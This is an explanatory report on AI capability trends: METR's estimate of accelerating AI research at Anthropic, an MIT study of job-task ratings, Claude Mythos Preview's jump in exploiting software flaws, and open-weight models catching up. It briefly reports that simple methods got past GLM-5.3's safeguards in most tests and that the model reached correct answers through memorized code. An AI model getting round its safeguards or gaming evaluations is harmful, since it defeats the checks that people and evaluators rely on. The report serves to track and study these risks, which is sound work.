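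One high score can't show whether capabilities jumped once or began improving faster. Better evidence on the rate of improvement comes from inside Anthropic. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on eleven weeks of access to staff and internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the company's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate of the ratio between the two rates as 1.9, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgment, based on other evidence as well, is that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were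 1.3 or 3.

The unreleased models matter to this estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept its pace. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes a finding from Anthropic that fits this reading: Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above the company's older trend. The later internal models contradict it because they continue along the steeper line.

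Some of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with other companies. When METR added those companies' models, the speedup fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR says the lower figure is closer to the truth if Anthropic trailed the frontier in 2025, but too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks. Epoch AI's public scores support the first explanation. In August 2025, Anthropic's best model was 5.6 points behind GPT-5, and by June 2026 Anthropic held the record. Over those ten months, its best score rose by 18 points and the frontier rose by 12.5, a ratio of 1.4, which matches METR's lower figure.

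Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's caution that the index may overstate improvement on messier work because it measures tasks that are easy to check. METR adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It roughly estimates that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gives these answers very little weight because people answered quickly, and because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

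Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR nonetheless criticized the company, finding that its public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

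McCandlish also said that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of the speed of progress within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The analysis was to include new safety and security measures and how the company measured up to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it has set for itself.

Future progress depends on whether the faster pace is a one-time change or the start of a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. Globaia reports calculations for both cases by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If progress continues at twice its old pace, 2027 will bring as much progress as two years did before. If there is a loop, the group's model gives four to five years' worth. METR's data fit both possibilities, because twelve months of scores are enough to show that progress has sped up but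 too few to show whether it is still accelerating.

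## Workers' ratings of AI on ordinary job tasks

Most of the release records come from programming and mathematics, but few jobs consist mainly of either. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested AI on a much wider range of tasks and asked people with experience of each job to rate the results. The researchers, most of them at MIT's FutureTech group, published the study in April 2026 and revised it in July.

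The title describes two ways AI can improve at the tasks people do at work. In a crashing wave, AI goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow group of tasks, giving the workers who do them little warning. In a rising tide, it gets somewhat better at almost everything at once. Mertens and colleagues found that AI is following the rising-tide pattern and improving quickly.

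### How the study worked

The tasks come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people in each occupation do. GPT-4 screened 18,786 of them, and the 11,768 kept were those where it estimated that a text-only language model would cut the time needed by at least 10 percent. GPT-5 then wrote concrete examples of the tasks. The revised study covers 6,648 tasks and 12,078 examples.

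One five-minute task is to produce three handwritten restaurant bills, with a happy-hour discount and separate taxes on food and alcohol. A four-hour task is to prepare a presentation on a software project that is running late. A week-long task is to create a nine-month program to train future managers at a manufacturing firm.

Forty-one models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, wrote answers of up to 700 words. The raters lived in the United States and had worked in the relevant occupation for at least six months. Each rater estimated how long the example task would take a person and scored five answers on a scale of 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A 7 means a manager would accept the answer without edits as minimally sufficient. An 8 means the answer is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better.

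Of 60,845 ratings, 60 percent were 7 or higher, 49.7 percent were 8 or higher, and 27 percent were 9. One answer that failed the restaurant task split a $12 plate of calamari between two groups at $6 each, although the plate was half price.

### Slope and suddenness

The curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted to all the ratings is

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(*t*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, in minutes. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so zero means 50 percent. The median task confirms the unit. It takes 2.75 hours, or 165 minutes, for which the formula gives the observed average of 60 percent. If *t* were in hours, it would give 71 percent.

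The curve for METR's software tasks is much steeper. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives METR's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at two task lengths, which are enough to draw its curve. The model succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks and 80 percent of the time on 15-minute ones.

| Human time | Job tasks, average of 41 models | Software tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
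|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 70% | 92% |
| 15 minutes | 67% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 59% | 19% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 9% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also one of the 41 models. The job-task curve for leading models from the time of its release is about five points higher than the average shown here, and about as flat.

In the table, the log-odds of success on software tasks fall by 2.3 for every tenfold increase in task length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average drop of 0.6 per doubling, or about 2 per tenfold increase. Mertens and colleagues put METR's slope at only 1.08, probably because they pooled models of very different ability, which flattens the curve. For a single model, the software slope is about seven times as steep as the slope for job tasks.

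Suppose a new model succeeds half the time on tasks ten times as long as those its predecessor completed half the time. With a slope of 2, success rises from 50 to 88 percent on the shorter tasks and from 12 to 50 percent on the longer ones. People who do that work would notice. With a slope of 0.27, the same gain raises success from 50 to 57 percent on the shorter tasks and from 43 to 50 percent on the longer ones.

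The improvement a worker experiences is the yearly gain in log-odds of success on a task of fixed length. It equals the slope multiplied by the growth rate of the time horizon, the length of task that models can handle. That growth rate may also differ between job tasks and METR's tasks. Going from 10 to 90 percent success takes a gain of 4.4. On job tasks, leading models gained 0.41 a year, so this would take almost 11 years. On METR's tasks, with a slope of 2, it takes a little over four years if the time horizon doubles every seven months, and about two and a half if it doubles every four.

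Even the crashing wave therefore takes years. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) describes METR's pattern in much the same way, with AI going from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding in just a few years. That is fast enough to disrupt a career, but it isn't a jump if a jump means a break from the earlier trend.

A flat curve doesn't rule out a jump either. A single new model could raise success by 20 points on every task, and the curve would be just as flat. Researchers have to compare successive models to rule out a jump.

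### Newer models and larger models

In the second quarter of 2024, leading models produced usable answers to about 60 percent of the tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, the figure was above 70 percent. Across tasks lasting from five minutes to 24 hours, success rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

Separate estimates for each quarter stay close to a steady trend, even though the first reasoning models appeared during this period. This is some evidence against a jump, but it covers only six quarters. Each estimate also averages between 3 and 10 models, which could easily hide a jump by one company's best model. The group of leading models for late 2024, for example, includes GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model.

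The study also ends with GPT-5, so it can't show whether progress on job tasks sped up in 2026, as METR found at Anthropic. If the study's trend continues to December 2026, leading models should produce usable answers to about 81 percent of 90-minute tasks. A much higher rating for today's models would suggest that progress has sped up.

Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. Models from 2025 beat those from 2023 and 2024 by 8 points on six-minute tasks and by 9 on ten-hour tasks. Model size made more difference on short tasks. Models with more than 100 billion parameters beat smaller ones by 10 points on six-minute tasks, 7 on ten-hour tasks and 5 on hundred-hour tasks. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may need extra training in how to combine many steps, which a bigger network alone doesn't provide. The lead shrinks only gradually, though, and some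 of the model sizes are estimates.

They also project that leading models will succeed on 88 to 97 percent of these tasks by 2030. They call this an upper bound because it assumes that recent progress continues, and they see reasons for progress to slow, such as the cost of ever more computing power.

### A short doubling time on a flat curve

In the same data, the length of task that leading models can complete at any given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. METR's main estimates of the doubling time for software are seven months and about four months.

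The flat curve makes this possible. For leading models, the log-odds of success fall by 0.308 for each tenfold increase in task length, so doubling the length lowers them by 0.308 × 0.301, or 0.093. A year of progress raises the log-odds by 0.411, so progress makes up for a doubling in 0.093 ÷ 0.411 years, or 2.7 months. But that doubling lowers the success rate by only about two percentage points, compared with about 15 on METR's tasks.

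Over the 15 months of the study, the task length at which leading models succeed 60 percent of the time grew from 1.5 hours to about 70 hours. The same progress raised their success rate on 90-minute tasks from 60 to just over 70 percent. The first change is so much larger because success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer. If they did not fall at all, the slightest improvement would make the doubling time for task length zero.

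The doubling time can be a misleading measure of progress. At the highest quality standard it is even shorter, at 1.6 months, but the failure rate takes 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve, compared with 2.2 to 2.8 years at the minimal standard. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates.

METR leaves a benchmark out of its main comparison if most models on it have a slope below 0.25 per doubling, because it considers the link between task length and success too weak for a time horizon to mean much. The slope for leading models on job tasks is 0.09, so by that standard the 2.7-month figure should not be compared with METR's doubling times.

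### How far to trust the ratings

The choice of tasks probably raises the success rates. GPT-4 removed tasks where it predicted AI would be of little help, and GPT-5 then rejected examples that a model couldn't answer in text or that lacked necessary information. The remaining examples cover the part of office work that suits a chatbot. They leave out finding the right files, asking colleagues and noticing that the instructions are wrong, which make up much of the difficulty of a real job.

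The format may also flatten the curve. GPT-5's instructions required each example to have a good answer of no more than three pages, and the models were then limited to 700 words. A week-long task therefore became a request to describe a training program, which is much less work than building one. Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit should hurt long tasks most and so make the curve steeper. That would be true if raters penalized thin answers, but if they accepted a good outline as the finished work, the limit would make the curve flatter.

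Some results suggest that the workers rated leniently. On one-hour tasks, the smaller models, including Llama 2 7B from 2023 and a Gemma model with only a billion parameters, got a passing score 59 percent of the time. It seems implausible that such models do more than half of anyone's one-hour tasks well enough to use. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech itself cited findings that AI was failing at more than 95 percent of remote freelance projects. Those are whole projects for paying clients, so the two results don't contradict each other, but success rates depend heavily on what counts as a task.

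Lenient ratings affect the trend less than the level, as long as raters were equally lenient toward old and new models. Inconsistent ratings are a greater threat to the slope, because randomness pulls every success rate toward the middle. Almost every answer had a single rater, so agreement between raters can hardly be checked. But randomness can't plausibly explain the whole difference from METR. As task length rises from five minutes to ten hours, success falls by 83 percentage points on METR's software curve and by 13 on the job-task curve. About 84 percent of the job-task ratings would have to be coin flips to flatten the software curve that much. In that case, the newer models' true lead would be about 50 points, rather than the measured 8.

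Other checks support the flat slope. The researchers excluded and replaced about 43 percent of the data they first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks and implausible times. Raters who passed every attention check gave the same slope as those who failed one. The slope was 0.36 in an early part of the study, when the answers appeared in a fixed order, and 0.24 after the researchers randomized the order.

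Errors in the time estimates are harder to rule out. If workers misjudge how long tasks take, short and long tasks get mixed together and the curve looks flatter than it is. Mertens and colleagues simulated this and found that estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to shrink METR's slope of 1.08 to the one they measured, which they consider implausible. However, their simulation added new errors to the reported times, which already contain any errors the workers made.

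A rough calculation can allow for errors in the reported times. The middle 80 percent of those times run from half an hour to 25 hours. If that spread includes the errors, a typical error of about 2.4-fold would explain the whole gap between the job-task curve and METR's, but three-quarters of the variation in reported times would then be noise, which seems too much. A typical error of twofold is easier to believe, and it would put the true slope near 0.5. People can differ this much in how long they take. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix software issues as the people who maintained the code. The job-task curve is probably steeper than it looks, but still much flatter than METR's.

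### Software tasks and job tasks

The breakdown by occupation doesn't support the idea that the two studies differ because software is unlike other work. Mertens and colleagues estimated the slope separately for 22 groups of jobs and found a statistically clear decline with task length in half of them. The steepest slope, 0.39, was in personal care and service. Computer and mathematical jobs had a slope of 0.29, close to the overall figure, but it should have been steeper if programming itself made the curve steep.

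The difference between the tests is a better explanation. METR gives a model tools and lets it work through many steps, and a program then usually scores the result as a pass or a fail. One wrong step can make the model fail the task, and longer tasks have more steps, so success falls quickly with length, as it does in multi-step arithmetic. In the MIT study, a model writes one answer and a person judges it as a whole, so a training plan with one weak paragraph may still be good enough.

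METR has also found that success falls only slowly with length in some tests. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82 percent of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67 percent about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects that a question about a long video needs few more steps than one about a short video. A week-long task that a model can answer in 700 words may likewise need few more steps than a shorter task.

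METR's steep curve also has weaknesses. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes METR for using contrived tasks and for timing a small, biased sample of people. The slope fell only from 1.08 to 0.99 when Mertens and colleagues removed very short tasks from METR's data. Those tasks might exaggerate the slope because models nearly always pass them.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's curve and found that it isn't equally steep everywhere. They fitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks, letting difficulty rise unevenly with task length, and found that it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A model that passed through this range could appear to leap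 ahead on METR's graph after a modest gain in ability. Outside the range, Nguyen and Fithian found that length predicts difficulty well, so the contrast with the job tasks remains.

Records of real use fall between the two studies. Anthropic (2026) analyzed conversations with Claude from November 2025, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which METR's horizon was about two hours. Success fell to 50 percent on tasks of about 3.5 hours in requests sent through the company's programming interface, and on tasks of about 19 hours in its chat app. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, success through the programming interface was roughly 60 percent on tasks under an hour and 45 percent on tasks over five hours. If typical tasks in these two groups take half an hour and ten hours, the slope is about 0.5, much closer to MIT's figure than to METR's.

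This is weak confirmation, because Claude judged both whether it had succeeded and how long a person would have needed. People also tend to bring Claude tasks they expect it to manage, and in the chat app they can split up a long task and correct mistakes as they go. That help would flatten the curve and may partly explain why the chat app's figure is so much longer. Anthropic's data for the programming interface consist of single exchanges, some from the middle of longer sessions.

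Both studies can therefore be right about what they measured. An employer who wants a draft that a person will read should expect something like the MIT curve, with steady gains on drafts of every kind. METR's curve is the better guide for an employer who wants an AI agent to carry out a long job alone, where a mistake in the middle spoils the result. AI could go from useless to useful for such a job in two to four years. Many jobs contain both kinds of work, so a worker could see AI's drafts improve a little every year and still be surprised by how soon it can take over a whole project.

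## A jump followed in detail: Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to put it on general sale, mainly because of its ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Several groups measured the model independently, and some of them later recorded how soon other models reached the same results. These measurements show how one advance spread from the first model to others.

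### The bend in Anthropic's trend

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the model, introduced the AECI, the company's own version of the ECI. The AECI uses Epoch AI's formula and about 300 models, but most of its hundreds of benchmarks are internal to Anthropic. Few models have been run on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so AECI scores aren't comparable with public ECI scores.

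To look for a change of pace, Anthropic's researchers kept only the models that had set a company record. They fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, then divided the later slope by the earlier slope. They ran this slope-ratio test three times, once with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The ratio was lowest, at 1.86, with the break at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), where the pace rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. It was highest, at 4.3, with the break at Opus 4.6 (February 2026), where the pace rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4.

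Most of this spread comes from the length of the later period. Suppose the company's models follow a line that rises 13.6 points a year, and then one new model scores 5.8 points above it. If *T* is the time in years between the break and the new model,

slope ratio = 1 + 5.8 ÷ (13.6 × *T*)

The ratio is about 3.6 if the break comes two months before the new model, 2.2 if it comes a little over four months before, and would be 1.4 if it came a full year before. The model and its gain are the same in all three cases, so the ratio is a poor guide to the size of a jump when only one or two models come after the break.

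The distance from the earlier line is a better measure of the jump. In the system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it. At that rate, the jump was worth about five months of progress, less than a twentieth of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

The five-month lead may be an overestimate. Anthropic's researchers found few benchmarks hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, so its score has wide error bars. They also found that the size of the bend varied considerably with the choice of benchmarks. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from May 2026, points out that other models usually enter such graphs on the day they go on general sale, whereas Mythos Preview enters on the day it was announced. If it were entered at June 9, when Anthropic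 released the model's successor, Claude Mythos 5, the lead would be three months.

Anthropic's graph also leaves out other companies. *How good is Mythos?* uses Anthropic's published benchmark results to estimate where Mythos Preview would fall on the public ECI. One version of the estimate puts the model about a month ahead of the industry's trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Another, using a different set of benchmarks, puts it two months ahead, with a range from 0.3 to 4.5 months. Anthropic had trailed OpenAI in 2025, so part of its five-month jump was probably catching up.

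Some of the scores behind these estimates are doubtful too. Mythos Preview solved 93.9 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. OpenAI had found faulty tests or descriptions in at least 82 of them, so a model that solved only the sound problems could score at most 83.6 percent. Mythos Preview must therefore have passed more than half of the faulty ones, perhaps because it had memorized some solutions. Anthropic's researchers looked for memorization and concluded that it wasn't the main reason for the improvement.

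Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which scored only one point above the earlier line. If everything the company trained had suddenly improved by five months' worth of progress, Opus 4.7 should have scored higher. The simple explanation in *Claude Mythos #3* is that Mythos is a larger model than Opus. On this view, Anthropic had learned to train a bigger class of model, and the extra size raised the score beyond what the usual progress would have.

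That would make Mythos Preview a one-time jump in capability, although METR's later data suggest a faster rate of progress. In April, Anthropic said it didn't know whether the faster pace would continue.

### Whether AI caused the jump

Under Anthropic's safety rules, AI crosses a danger threshold if it doubles the pace of AI progress, so a slope ratio near or above 2 needed an explanation. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI's help with research had not caused the bend.

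The most direct evidence is that Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and found that they had received no significant help from the AI models of the time. Outsiders can't check this because the company keeps the research details confidential, though it shared some with external reviewers.

Anthropic also followed up on early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. Each contribution was real, but smaller than people had first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified.

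Third, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without any AI. But research also depends on computing power, and Anthropic calculated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold gain would speed it up by about 30 percent.

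The last reason is that any AI that helped build Mythos Preview was an earlier model, so the bend can't measure what Mythos Preview itself would add to later research.

These reasons make it plausible that human research produced the jump, and they fit the explanation based on size. They don't fit easily with METR's rough estimate in November that AI accounted for about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration since October 2025. Human research can have produced the jump and METR's estimate can still be right only if AI contributed much more to later models than to Mythos Preview.

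### Seven months ahead in computer security

The strongest claims about Mythos Preview concerned computer security. In June 2026, Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a separate index, using a modified version of its general method. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the model about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in the same month as Mythos Preview, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

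*How good is Mythos?* gave a much smaller estimate a month earlier. It pools the security results available at the time and puts Mythos Preview about three weeks ahead of trend, slightly behind GPT-5.5. Even the upper end of its range is only 2.6 months ahead.

The two estimates differ mainly because they use different data. Some evaluators had tested a version of Mythos Preview from before its training was complete that was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. The May analysis also relies heavily on CyberGym, a benchmark built from 1,507 known flaws in real software, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8. Epoch AI considers CyberGym scores close to their practical ceiling, so the benchmark may no longer separate the best models. Newer, harder benchmarks showed a large gap.

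Epoch AI's estimate is therefore the better one, though still imprecise. Much of the lead comes from four sets of tests, and the intervals for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 overlap. The index also mostly covers exploiting a flaw that somebody has already described to the model, which is one part of security work.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The evidence of a jump is less clear for finding weaknesses, which an attacker has to do before exploiting them. No public benchmark of this skill was still hard enough to separate the best models, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 major software organizations disclosed each month. The count was 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May.

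These increases came as spending surged. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search for flaws, and OpenAI was funding a similar program. The May count was about 3.6 times the 2025 average. If organizations also spent 3.6 times as much on searching and found as many flaws per dollar as before, the whole increase could have happened without a better model. To separate the effect of spending from that of better models, somebody would also have to record the cost of each discovery.

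There is some evidence that earlier models were already good at this work. According to the security company AISLE, even small open-weight models could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

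Other organizations were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, reported few false alarms, which matters because people have to check every report. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws. Its main advantages in finding them were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws were serious.

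### Doubling times that did not last

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures security skills with time horizons like METR's, but at a success rate of 80 percent. It timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which raises the implied growth from almost threefold a year to almost sixfold.

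Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI couldn't say by how much, because the tasks had become too easy. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. It did so even under a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI sets to keep results comparable with those of older models.

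The February estimate doesn't depend on any one model. When AISI's researchers left out each earlier model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Other groups found a similar pace. METR's software tasks imply a doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024, and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the research firm Lyptus's figure of 5.7 months since 2024. The two new models stood out against this already steep trend, and AISI considers it unclear whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

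AISI also tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, the network has no active defenders, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The early version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Two months earlier, Opus 4.6 had reached step 28 in its best attempt. As with multi-step arithmetic, models were completing more of the steps before any model completed all of them.

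The version released to partners completed the same test in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second, harder simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI notes that a later version of the same model can change the estimate of what the best AI can do. A graph with one point per product name does not show such changes.

### From one company to several

Anthropic gave organizations that maintain important software access to Mythos Preview through a program called Project Glasswing, to give defenders a head start. They were allowed to use the model only for security work. When Anthropic announced the model, it estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release one with similar security skills.

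The first serious rival appeared about three weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts. The early Mythos Preview had completed it in 3 of 10, a difference that could easily be chance.

GPT-5.5 did worse than the stronger version of Mythos Preview in AISI's later figures, with three successes to its six. But if two equally good models had nine successes between them, a gap at least that large would occur more than a third of the time. The harder benchmarks in Epoch AI's index give better evidence that Mythos Preview was still ahead. OpenAI had matched the early version within weeks, but not the version that Anthropic's partners were using.

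OpenAI can't have copied Mythos Preview in three weeks, so it must have been developing similar abilities already. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that security skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working without supervision. Any company whose models improve in these ways should then reach similar results. A company is therefore less likely to keep a long lead in security unless it also has a long lead in general ability.

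By the summer, completing the 32-step attack was no longer rare. In a joint assessment first published in July and updated in August, UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) counted four publicly released closed models that had done it. The best of them succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts, as often as the version of Mythos Preview that went to partners. But the testers had switched off the US models' safeguards. Ordinary customers can't do that, so the capability is largely out of their reach even in models they can buy.

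### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models make a capability much harder to restrict, because the developer can't monitor or withdraw copies that people have downloaded. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

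AISI measured this by finding the older closed model with the most similar results and counting the months between the two release dates. It first gave each model five attempts at each of 70 separate security tasks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 from February. CAISI separately reached the same conclusion about GLM-5.2. In AISI's simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few simulations and a model may stall for reasons unrelated to its security skills.

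On Epoch AI's security index, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Open-weight models lag less in general ability, by about four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
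|---|---|---|---|
| 70 security tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| 70 security tasks (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated networks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| Security index (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |

The figures from July and October don't show that the lag grew, because they come from different tests and models. AISI also warned that its figure could not be used to predict how soon an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview. All the closed models in its comparison came out before the jump. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the old trend. If open-weight developers had stayed four to seven months behind that trend, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview, or until the spring of 2027.

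How close open-weight models have come to Mythos Preview depends on what counts as a match. Kimi K3, released in July by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts, a little over three months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Judged by that single success, open-weight models had nearly caught up. But UK AISI / CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models reached 28.5. On ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level of exploit, while the leading models did so on 20 tasks on average.

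GLM-5.3, which came out in August, got much closer. On September 29, five Anthropic researchers announced in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They also found that simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so the scores deserve a close look. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports the main result, which is that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. It took an open-weight model only four or five months to nearly match Mythos Preview on that test.

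GLM-5.3 ranks lower on other tests. Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, put it slightly ahead of Claude Mythos 5 on CyberGym, but that test no longer separates the best models well. On ExploitBench, which scores how far a model gets on each task, GLM-5.3 reached 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 reached 78.0 percent. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of thirteen simulated attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but the company had seen closed models begin to make this kind of progress in December 2025.

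Memorization makes these scores harder to interpret. In a separate test of finding flaws in public software, code that GLM-5.3 had memorized during training contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen the same behavior in closed models, so memorization may raise the scores of both open and closed models. It would distort the lag between them only if it raised one group's scores more.

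The estimate of six to seven months doesn't settle whether GLM-5.3 has reached the level of Mythos Preview, because the result depends on the starting date. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, before the jump, while counting back from the estimate's publication in October gives mid-March or mid-April, around the time of the jump. The safest conclusion is that open-weight models matched Mythos Preview on one demanding test within five months but had not clearly matched it overall by October. Five months is faster than the 11 to 14 months implied by the old trend, at least for exploiting known flaws.

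AISI's July results show that the best open-weight model was then at the level of closed models from before the jump. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) had argued in June that open-weight models had already closed the gap. Glasswing's partners therefore had at least four months in which no open-weight model matched Mythos Preview on the harder tests, and they used the program to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

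There is less evidence about how much attackers use these abilities. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical disclosures known as "Black October" and reports that security teams were under strain. But a disclosure means that somebody found and reported a flaw, so a rising count may largely reflect defenders' use of AI. To measure attackers' use, investigators would need to establish which model, if any, attackers used in each break-in.

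## How long until others match the leader

On average, the best open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months. Epoch AI put the lag on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) at three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months for January to late May 2026. Yet on the same index, open-weight developers took 16 months to match GPT-4 and eight to match GPT-5. The averages are shorter because the count starts later and a near miss counts as a match.

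### How to compute a lag

For each day, Epoch AI's researchers take the best open-weight model released by then and find the latest day on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. They count the days between the two dates, then average these counts to get the lag.

To judge whether an open-weight model has caught up with a closed one, Epoch AI resamples the benchmark scores at random many times, so that some scores appear more than once and others drop out, and recalculates its index each time. The open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations, even if the closed model scores higher in 94 percent of them. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the lag for 2026 rose from four months to six.

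The gap in points gives a rough check. It averaged 8 points in 2026 (90 percent interval: 7 to 11). The frontier has recently gained 14 points a year, so 8 points take about seven months, which is closer to the strict estimate than to the lenient one. The gap was about 7 points in the earlier period, so the rise from three months to four is probably too small to mean much.

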